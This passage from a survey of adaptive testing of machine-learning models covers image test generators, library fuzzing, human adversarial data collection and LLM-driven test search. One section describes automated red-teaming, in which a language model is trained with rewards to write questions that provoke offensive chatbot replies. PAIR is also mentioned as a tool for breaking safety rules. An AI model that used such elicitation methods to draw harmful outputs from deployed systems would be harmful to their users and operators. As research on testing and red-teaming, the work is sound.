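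However, the original test sets already detected 100% of the planted faults for digits and 92.5% for eyes, so for the first experiment the researchers removed the most informative images before using DeepMetis to improve the rest. One of the faults the weakened digit set missed was the loss of about 90% of the training data. The left-out mutants came from the same tool as the others, so real faults may be harder to detect. The method also has to train the network many times, which is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large language model.

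### When the test image is wrong

These tools usually assume that a changed image keeps the label of its seed. If a generator turns a 5 into a readable 6 and the network classifies it as a 6, the tool reports an error although the network is right. Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often this happens in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators, including their own DeepJanus. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels, and the researchers adapted DeepXplore to test one network at a time. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model, which then draws the image. DeepJanus moves points on a digit's curves, as DeepMetis does. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, all starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from photographs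 of pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image. An image counted as valid if both could assign it to some class in the task. The table gives the percentage of valid images and, after the slash, the percentage of those that still had their original label. It leaves out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
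|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

For house numbers, an average of only 38% of valid images kept their label. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but nearly all showed a different digit from the seed, so fewer than one in ten of its reported errors was real. The results for photographs are less certain because they come from 20 images per tool, and the assessors agreed on only half of Sinvad's.

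Automatic checks did not solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators, each of which trains a network to reproduce the training images and rejects any image the network reproduces badly. The validators' verdicts matched people's on 78% of images overall, but on only 11% and 16% of DeepXplore's digits. They rejected most of these digits because the background was no longer pure black, which does not stop a person from reading the digit. They also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, although people found 40% of them meaningless. Both validators measure resemblance to the training data, so even a perfect one would accept a convincing 6 labelled "5".

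### Diffusion models and other image generators

Image generators have improved a great deal since then, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these improvements make the tests more reliable. The study used the same genetic algorithm with three kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and rebuild them, a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and a diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step.

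Each kind draws an image from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The search changes that list, draws the image and runs the classifier. The image's score is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other. An image of a cat with 70% for "cat" and 20% for "dog" scores 0.5, and a negative score means the image was misclassified. The search keeps the 10 best of 25 vectors and replaces the rest with new ones made by combining and changing those 10. It doubles the size of the changes whenever the best score stops improving.

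Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 assessors to judge the results. This table gives the number of misclassifications that the assessors confirmed as real errors, out of all those the search found from up to 100 seeds.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small images of animals and vehicles | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
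| Photographs of teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Photographs of pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

With the larger of two initial step sizes, the diffusion model did best on the three harder tasks and worst on the two simple ones. With the smaller step, it found fewer misclassified house numbers (66 instead of 95), but more of them were real errors (15 instead of 4). Choosing the step size by the number of misclassifications would therefore have meant finding fewer real errors.

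The comparison gave each search the same number of iterations, not the same time. For the small images of animals and vehicles, the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds to generate an image and the GAN took less than 0.002 seconds. At the average number of iterations, the diffusion model spent about 11 minutes generating images per misclassification and the GAN about one second. The GAN would find more real errors in an hour, but people would have to look at about 14 of its images for each real error, compared with two or three from the diffusion model. The diffusion model is the better choice when people's time is scarcer than computing time.

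A tester can also make a GAN draw more typical images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this by moving each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

This adjustment, called truncation, has no effect at $\psi = 1$, and lower values give more realistic but less varied images. The researchers then mixed each image with one from a rival class and searched for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's answer. For handwritten digits, 504 seeds without truncation gave 11 tests that people confirmed as valid, while 455 seeds with $\psi = 0.6$ gave 20. An adaptive version, which lowered $\psi$ for a seed only until the classifier accepted it, gave 15 valid tests from 161 seeds.

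The best setting depended on the images. On small colour photographs, the adaptive version did barely better than no truncation, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 gave 16 valid tests from 118 seeds. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that mixing finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone, but on pictures of clothing, truncation alone did about twice as well as the best mixing method. The study aimed for only 25 tests per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

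### Fuzzing the libraries underneath

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly fuzzed the software that runs neural networks, as well as the networks. Programmers wrote that software, so code coverage is meaningful again, and a mistake in the software can affect every network that uses it. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FUEL, which tests the libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Each test is a short program that defines a small network and gives it some input.

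FUEL runs the program twice, once directly and once through the library's compiler, which rewrites the network to run faster. The two runs should give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. An output of 100, for example, may differ by about 0.1. There are three possible outcomes, and each gives different feedback:

- If the results differ, or only one run crashes, FUEL has found a possible bug and writes a report.
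- If both runs crash, the test is probably invalid, and FUEL keeps the error message.
- If both runs succeed and agree, FUEL records which parts of the library's code the test executed.

One language model reads this feedback and summarises what to try next, and a second writes the next test from the summary. A separate search picks which of the library's operations to include, because language models tend to choose common ones that are already well tested. If the test was invalid, the models try to repair it. Repair matters because Yang and colleagues found that 290 of 610 tests from an earlier tool, WhiteFox, were invalid. One of them tried to multiply two matrices that each had 2 rows and 10 columns, which is impossible. Changing the first to 2 rows and 2 columns fixed the test, which then reached new code.

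FUEL covered 4.48% more lines of PyTorch and 9.14% more of TensorFlow than four earlier tools, and found 104 previously unknown bugs. The libraries' developers have confirmed 93 of the bugs and fixed 53. Their confirmation is stronger evidence than the coverage figures or a count of misclassified images, because they are responsible for the software and agreed that it was wrong. In one case, a test multiplied a table of whole numbers by a table of decimals, both returned by the same operation. PyTorch handled this correctly when it ran the program directly, but its compiler crashed. If the direct run and the compiled version had given the same wrong answer, FUEL would have recorded a pass.

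## People and language models writing tests together, from 2019

Darkening an image slightly rarely changes what it shows, but changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning. If a program alters sentences at random, the old answers may therefore no longer be right. A person can write a new sentence and give the correct answer. In adversarial data collection, people see how the model answers each attempt and use this to write one it gets wrong. Researchers then retrain the model on the results and begin a new round.

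### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied this to natural language inference. The model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each round went as follows:

1. A paid worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement that the label fitted.
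2. The model answered, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.
5. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as test sets and trained a new model on the remaining statements, including those the old model had got right.

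One passage contrasted melee weapons, which people use hand to hand, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons were good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this statement as definitely correct.

The first round used BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The later rounds used several separately trained copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

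| Round | Model | Statements that were confirmed errors | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |

Retraining can't explain the whole drop in error rate after the first round, because the researchers also switched to a better model. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while the third added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round error rate was 6.9%. The fall from 8.1% in the second round to 6.9% is therefore the better estimate of the effect of one round of retraining.

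The next table shows how BERT's accuracy on each round's test set changed as the researchers added training data. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

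The first figure is zero by design, since the round 1 test set contains only statements that this model got wrong. Each round's data raised accuracy on the tests of later rounds by only about four percentage points at most. BERT's accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary test set, hardly changed (91.3% before, 90.9% after).

RoBERTa, trained on all the training data, reached 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets. A version that saw the statements without the passages reached 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the later tests are hard. It also suggests that RoBERTa's small advantage over guessing on those tests came mostly from clues in how workers phrased their statements.

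### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform. It began with four tasks: language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Confirmed errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples, depending on the task. As with any adaptive search, these aren't error rates in ordinary use. The 33% for language inference must also have been calculated differently from the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported for their three rounds, since those rounds supplied over 99% of that task's examples.

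For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the tests over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. This is better evidence of improvement than a falling error rate across the rounds, because the analysts who supplied the training data did not write HateCheck's tests. For positive and negative texts, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch.

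### Do questions written to fool a model drift from the task?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested the method in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), with 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. They assigned each writer to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages. A writer earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model.

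The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial test sets. For example, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions in one such set, compared with 12.8% after training on standard questions. But on nine of 12 test sets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions, and on six the difference was more than ten percentage points.

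On one of those sets, about biomedicine, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 35.1% of questions after training on standard questions. The figure was 30.3% after training on a random sample of questions whose writers were trying to fool it, and 23.5% after training on only the questions that did fool it. So questions written to fool the model were less useful for training than standard ones, and the successful ones were the least useful.

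The kinds of questions also changed. In samples of 1,130 questions each, the standard group's had 148 "when" questions, while those that fooled BERT had only 50. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers noticed BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. That is sensible for finding failures, but it makes the resulting set a less reliable measure of how well BERT answers the questions people normally ask.

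Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that one round was too few. They collected language inference data over 20 rounds in three ways: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. Each round added 550 statements per method, all about the same ten passages. The test set was about 1,000 statements that experts wrote without a model. The data collected with no model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more of it after that helped little. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the data collected with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the data collected with no model.

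This is good but limited evidence against the claim that adversarial data only helps on adversarial tests. The test statements were about the same ten passages as the training data, so the study doesn't show that the advantage carries over to new passages. Few projects would have the resources for 20 rounds on a broad task.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using collections of a model's failures as benchmarks. Selecting only the questions a model fails leaves out whatever it already does well, even if those skills are essential to the task. A new model can also score higher just by failing different questions. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 1,000 questions and a new model fails a different 100. The new model would score 100% on a benchmark made of the old model's failures, although both models answer 90%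 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural questions are a risk. They recommend combining adversarial data with ordinary data, testing on all earlier rounds as well as good fixed test sets, and collecting errors from several different models. These steps would restore much of the lost coverage, but by recommending them Kiela and colleagues concede Bowman and Dahl's main point, that the adversarial questions can't serve as a benchmark on their own. Bowman and Dahl see a use for competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems.

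### Unfairness to the model that people tried to fool

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 models. Most of their experiments used automatic filtering, which discards existing questions if simple classifiers can answer them from a model's internal representations. On one language-inference set, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

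The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model as it did. Stronger filters kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so part of the extra difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrong labels.

There is less evidence about questions that people wrote. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa, which the workers had been trying to fool, scored well below that. Phang and colleagues consider this too little evidence for a firm conclusion, because few collections of such questions exist. They advise against measuring the questions' difficulty with the model that people tried to fool.

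Most of this is harmless when a developer is testing a single model and nobody uses the tests to rank it against others, because the developer wants tests aimed at that model's weaknesses.

Expense and time are problems for any use of the method. Each Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two earlier collections. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected reading comprehension questions against three models of increasing strength, and each valid question took longer to obtain as the models got stronger.

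### AdaTest

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, uses templates to speed up test writing. A tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as understanding negation, and writes templates that test them. The template "I don't [like/love/enjoy] the [food/seat/crew]" produces nine sentences that a model should classify as negative. Test results lead to new templates only if the tester thinks of them.

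Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave the writing to a large language model and left the judgement to a person. Their tool, AdaTest, works like this:

1. The person names a topic and writes a few tests, each with an expected answer.
2. AdaTest runs them on the system under test and scores how close each one comes to failing, or how badly it fails.
3. It shows the highest-scoring tests to a language model (GPT-3 at the time), which proposes similar ones.
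4. AdaTest runs the proposals and scores them too.
5. The person accepts, corrects or rejects them, and can sort them into narrower topics.
6. The accepted tests become examples for the next set of proposals.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates an audit that included a topic called "Sanitation work". The model under test wrongly associated such jobs with negative sentiment in four of six tests. The invented sentences and scores below show how a tester could arrive at such a topic. The tester starts with "Profession" and expects every sentence to be neutral. The score is the model's probability for "negative", and a score above 50% is a possible failure.

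| Round | Sentence | Score | Person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | She is a librarian. | 4% | passes |
| Start | She is a street sweeper. | 58% | failure |
| 1 | He collects the rubbish on our street. | 71% | accepts as a failure |
| 1 | She inspects the city's sewers. | 83% | accepts as a failure |
| 1 | He hates cleaning offices. | 97% | rejects, since "negative" is right |
| 2 | He empties septic tanks. | 91% | accepts as a failure |
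| 2 | My sister manages a recycling plant. | 12% | passes |
| 2 | The plumber finally fixed our drain. | 64% | changes the expected answer to "positive" and accepts |

After round 1, the person moves the three failures into a new topic, "Sanitation work". The only examples in GPT-3's prompt are now those three, so its next proposals are about waste and drains rather than professions in general.

The model classified the highest-scoring sentence in round 1 correctly. Without the person's judgment, GPT-3 would have imitated that sentence and produced more sentences about people who hate their jobs. Fully automated generators, which researchers also began to build in 2022, must rely on a model or a rule for this judgment.

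Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with experts and non-experts on commercial and research models across eight tasks. They report that people were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs with AdaTest as with existing methods. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) describes a comparison with CheckList in which participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

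This suggests that AdaTest saves time, but many of its tests are variations of failures it has already found. As in the comparison of MORLOT with random testing, counting separate failure modes would be more informative than counting failures.

### Fixing a topic and testing it again

Each accepted test has a correct answer, so it can serve as training data. The developer retrains the model on the failures and runs AdaTest on the same topic again to check whether the model has learned a shortcut. After training on the sanitation examples, it might label every sentence containing "drain" neutral, including complaints about a blocked drain. The tester would add those complaints as new tests and retrain again. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that people could fix bugs this way without introducing new bugs.

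In one AdaTest experiment, the system under test was a RoBERTa model that classifies whether two questions have the same meaning. A person and GPT-3 repeated the loop on six concepts from CheckList until failures became difficult to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a later tool, CoDev, which trains a separate small model on each concept and searches for sentences on which the small model and the main model give different outputs. On the repaired model, CoDev quickly found about five further kinds of bug per concept, each with many failures. AdaTest had missed these bugs because the person and GPT-3 were no longer producing new kinds of test.

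### What people add

Rastogi and colleagues interviewed experts in safe and fair AI while they thought aloud, and then redesigned AdaTest to make better use of what people do well. These strengths include schematization, which means organising scattered failures into a meaningful structure, and hypothesis testing, in which a person guesses why the model failed and looks for tests that would check the guess. In the sanitation example, a tester might suspect that the model reacts to words about dirt rather than to low-status jobs. Sentences about surgeons cleaning wounds and about supermarket cashiers would help distinguish the two explanations.

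The new version, AdaTest++, displays the topics as a tree so testers can see what they have covered. It also suggests new topics separately from new tests, and has a "Not sure" option for outcomes testers can't confidently judge. In Rastogi and colleagues' user studies, participants found stereotyped portrayals of groups, unfair allocation of opportunities or resources, questionable correlations and misinformation. The analysis was qualitative, so it is more informative about how people search than about how many more failures the redesign helps them find.

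*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, 2023) describes AdaVision, which does the same for images. The tester types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a very large collection of web images. The tester marks a few of the model's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision retrieves more pictures like the failures. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try. Because the tool retrieves pictures instead of generating them, it avoids the meaningless images that some generators produce. The tester still has to check that the failures form a coherent group that matters for the intended use. Misread stop signs half hidden by branches would be such a group, but similar colours alone might not be enough to make one.

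More recent studies examine how people use such help. Cai's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology reverses the roles, with people from software-engineering backgrounds writing the test scenarios and an AI system prompting them with ideas meant to break fixed habits of thought. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), an interview study, describes how professional testers use language models in a five-step process. It finds that testers rely on human checks because they know the models invent things, and concludes that success depends as much on the tester's expertise as on the model's abilities. However, interviews only show what testers say they do, and a tester who reports checking every output may still miss errors.

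*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) studies how people correct a judge model's scores. The researchers observed people who use such judges at work and recorded how they inspected the scores, what made them want to change one, and what kind of feedback they gave. The tasks included rating essays for persuasiveness from 1 to 6. In a tool like AdaTest, where the score determines which tests the language model imitates, one correction would affect every later round.

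## Language models generating questions from another model's errors, from 2022

In AdaTest, a language model wrote the tests and a person decided which results were failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to make that decision, so the loop could run without anyone reading the results. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and also used Gopher to write the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. It estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive.

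### Reusing failures as examples

Perez and colleagues first prompted Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 different questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew a reply that the classifier judged offensive. The researchers then used these results in three ways:

- They put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{10r}$. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with $r = 0.1$.
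- They trained the question writer on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- They trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rose with $r$ and a penalty for moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

The examples raised the failure rate with little loss of variety, while training on the failures gave a similar rate with less variety. Reinforcement learning raised the rate most. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so a developer would learn about one weakness from thousands of failures. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid workers.

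*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a similar generator that is also rewarded for variety within each batch of questions. Without that reward, the generator produced only a very narrow set of prompts, including one that repeated the words "would you".

The classifier also limits what the loop can find. People can review its false alarms, but if it misses a kind of offensive reply, that kind never appears among the failures used to generate new questions. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the classifier's threshold, which reduces the misses but adds false alarms. They recommend the method as a complement to manual testing, and their data support this. Of the questions that paid workers wrote, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's first questions, so the two approaches were likely to find different failures.

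### Searching over topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches for whole topics instead of single questions. A language model (GPT-4) proposes a description of a dataset, generates matching questions and answers, and refines the description over several rounds. To test knowledge and skills, the search targets topics that are difficult, important and likely to produce a new pattern of scores across models. For example, two models may score alike on general history but far apart on the history of trade. Without the importance criterion, the search could settle on trivia that nobody needs a model to know. Li and colleagues report that the datasets produced 22% more model errors than existing benchmarks.

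A difficult topic still doesn't tell a developer what goes wrong within it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, therefore divide their budget between finding new topics and examining known errors more closely. Their tool works like this:

1. It takes some starting questions from an existing benchmark.
2. It chooses between a broad search and a local one, and then picks an earlier question to build on. Both choices use Monte Carlo tree search, with the share of wrong answers as the reward.
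3. In the broad search, a language model sees one representative of each group of earlier questions and writes a question on a different topic. In the local search, it changes names or details in the chosen question.
4. The language model uses web search and a Python interpreter to construct the question and check the answer.
5. The model under test answers, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference answer. The result updates the counts for that branch.

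The tool only generates questions with a checkable answer, which makes the oracle more reliable than a classifier of offensive language. This restriction also means the tool can't test advice, summaries or anything else where several answers would be acceptable.

Huang and colleagues compared it with two earlier tools, AutoDetect and PAIR. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was the system under test. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama got wrong.

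| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67 | 46 | 86 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 46 | 38 | 90 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 45 | 35 | 75 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 38 | 44 | 71 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56 | 40 | 78 |

PAIR was designed to get models to break their safety rules, so it is a weak baseline for this task. AutoDetect is a fairer comparison, and ProbeLLM beat it by 19 to 44 percentage points. Across all 12 models in the study, the error rates ProbeLLM found ranged from 31% to 90%. An average test cost less than ten cents in model use.

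After the search, a language model describes each error, and ProbeLLM groups the failures by question and error. It then shows a language model the most typical failures in each group, along with borderline failures, each paired with a similar question that the model under test got right. These pairs help show where the weakness ends. If a model miscalculates dates across a leap year but handles other dates correctly, the description of the weakness should mention leap years, not dates in general.

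For Llama, this produced 19 groups, compared with 4 from the errors on the original benchmarks. The two sets contained almost the same number of grouped failures (239 and 241), so the extra groups don't simply come from having more errors. Some may come from the local search, which writes near-copies of one question. A dozen near-copies would form a small group even if they all repeated a single error.

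### From an error to its cause

In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) diagnosed each error before writing a new question. They collected GPT-5.2's wrong answers to questions about texts, tables and databases of linked facts. For each one, GPT-5.2 filled in a "difficulty card" with the reasoning step that failed and the input feature that triggered the failure. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to say which of two plans was cheaper per month. The table gave one price per month and the other per year, and the model compared them without converting.

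If the model had all the information but reasoned badly, StressEval builds a new table with the same trap, using fictitious names so that the model can't remember the answer. For example, plan P1 might cost \$9 a month and plan P2 \$96 a year. A model that skips the conversion would choose P1, although P2 works out at \$8 a month. StressEval writes out the necessary steps before it writes the question.

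If the model lacked a fact, StressEval combines it with another fact from the original source. Suppose the model didn't know that Wi-Fi 7 supports channels up to 320 MHz wide, and the source gives 160 MHz as the limit for the previous version. The new question could be how many times wider the new limit is. Such questions are answerable, but they mostly confirm a gap the tester already knows about.

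Two language-model reviewers then check each question. One checks that the question is answerable and that the source supports the answer. The other tries to solve the question and checks that it contains the intended difficulty. StressEval keeps only the questions that pass both reviews. Chen and colleagues report that several leading models did substantially worse on the new questions than on the original ones.

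The main weakness is that GPT-5.2 made the original errors, diagnosed them and produced the new questions and answers. A model that once failed to convert a yearly price may make the same mistake when it works out the correct answer to a new question, which would then penalise models that get it right. Writing out the steps before the answer reduces this risk. Having a different model review the answer, or calculating it from the table with a short program, would reduce the risk further.

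*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) diagnoses weaknesses by grouping tasks mainly by which models fail them, rather than by examining individual errors. A science question and an arithmetic problem can therefore belong together if the same models get both wrong. Saban ran the method on results from 18 models and 2,664 tasks. It formed 25 groups from the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and a language model named each group after reading five examples. Each name is only a hypothesis about a shared cause of the failures in that group.

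The groups can guide a short test of a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups from the others, and ranked the groups by how badly the omitted model did on a small number of tasks. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking matches the ranking from all the tasks, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation.

| Method of choosing tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
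|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread evenly over benchmarks | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain tasks first | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread over FailureScope's groups | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Spreading the tasks over the groups was clearly best with 50 tasks, but hardly better than random with 25 and no longer best with 100. The comparison also favours this method, because the measure is based on a ranking of the groups and the other methods choose tasks without considering the groups. There is also some doubt about the results because twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with averages.

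These steps only select existing tasks. GPT-5.4 then wrote 2,424 new candidate tasks aimed at the groups, and 1,203 passed validation. A developer could use the valid ones to check whether a suspected weakness appears in new questions, but would have to discard about half of the generated tasks.

### Questions about a meeting

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft method for finding weaknesses in one type of product, assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. The search learns which kinds of thinking the assistants get wrong, such as remembering who said what, putting events in order or listing every action item.

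Each round begins with a planner, a language model that receives the earlier questions and scores but not the transcript. The planner chooses ten strategies, which in the first round all explore untried kinds of thinking. Later strategies may also repeat a productive kind in another part of the meeting, or replace one that has found nothing. A second model reads the transcript and turns each strategy into a question that a participant might ask. After a check that the question is natural and answerable, the assistant answers it.

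The judge model receives only the transcript, the question and the answer. It isn't told which weakness the planner was targeting, so that information can't bias it towards a lower score. It scores the answer's faithfulness and completeness, each from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

The planner uses a score for each kind of thinking that works like the branch values in Monte Carlo tree search. The score is the share of questions that failed, counting a near miss as half a failure, plus a bonus for kinds the search has seldom tried. After 50 questions, a kind with no failures in four tries would score slightly higher (0.99) than one with three failures in ten (0.93).

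Khairy and colleagues found failures in 7.1% of answers with this search and 2.9% with random questions, which would be about 14 failures instead of 6 in a full run of 200 questions. The planner contributed the largest part of the difference. This comparison is better evidence for adaptive testing than one with an old benchmark would be, because both methods produced new questions about the same meetings.

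The search also found failures in 5.2% of answers from GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 15.3% from GPT-4.1-mini, which matches the expected ranking of the three assistants. Over 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or statements attributed to the wrong speaker.

How many of these failures are real depends on the judge's accuracy. On a separate set of 90 answers, 85% of the failures the judge reported were real, and it found 81% of all failures. But that set contained many deliberately weak or damaged answers, whereas naturally occurring failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and that the judge finds 81% of them but also wrongly reports 2% of the good answers. It would report about 40 real failures and 19 false ones, so about a third of its reports would be wrong.

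### Choosing 400 pairs out of 11,466

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether customer-service agents follow company policy when they take actions such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. It uses requests near the policy's boundaries, where a small change to the request should change what the agent does. The tester sees only the conversations, not the policy.

AdaT² begins with 24 exploratory conversations in which a language model plays the customer. It then extracts short statements of the rules from the agent's replies. An airline's agent might explain that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. In a plain test of this statement, a customer with two business-class flights asks to change only the first to economy, and the agent should refuse.

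AdaT² then pairs statements with instructions for changing a test. The instruction "make two related inputs equal" leads to a request to change both flights to economy, which the agent should allow. The instruction "set a numeric input to zero" does not apply, because a cabin change contains no number. In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs, but a run could try at most 400, about 3.5% of them.

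Results determine which pairs the run tries. AdaT² first takes the statement whose wording is least like those that already have a changed test. It then gives each instruction $k$ that it hasn't yet tried with that statement a score:

$$f(k) = q(\theta_k)\; q(\mu_k)\; \gamma^{m_k}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that the instruction applies to a statement, and $\mu_k$ is the average reward of the tests it produces. A test's reward is 1 if the agent passes, 0.5 if the judge model can't decide, and 0 if the agent fails. The function $q$ gives an optimistic estimate of each quantity, and this estimate is higher when there are few results. The last factor, with $\gamma = 0.5$, halves the score for each of the $m_k$ earlier attempts with that instruction. This rule adapts the Bayes-UCB algorithm.

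The table shows the ninth attempt of an invented run that starts with no preference among instructions. (The real one starts with a preference for instructions that usually apply.)

| What has happened with the instruction | $q(\theta_k)$ | $q(\mu_k)$ | Reuse factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Tried once, and the agent passed the test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
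| Tried once, and the agent failed the test | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Tried once, but did not apply | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The search tries the untried instruction next. Among the others, it scores an instruction that led to a passed test above one that led to a failure, which is the reverse of nearly every search described so far. Lin and colleagues chose this because a failed test may come from a fault in the agent, a badly written test or an error by the judge, and the tester can't tell which. They assume that the agent follows its policy most of the time, so a pass suggests that the test was sound. This scoring could lead the search to avoid instructions that expose real faults, but that did not happen in their main experiment, where the changed tests revealed 10 of the 12 faults that a human expert confirmed and the plain tests revealed 2.

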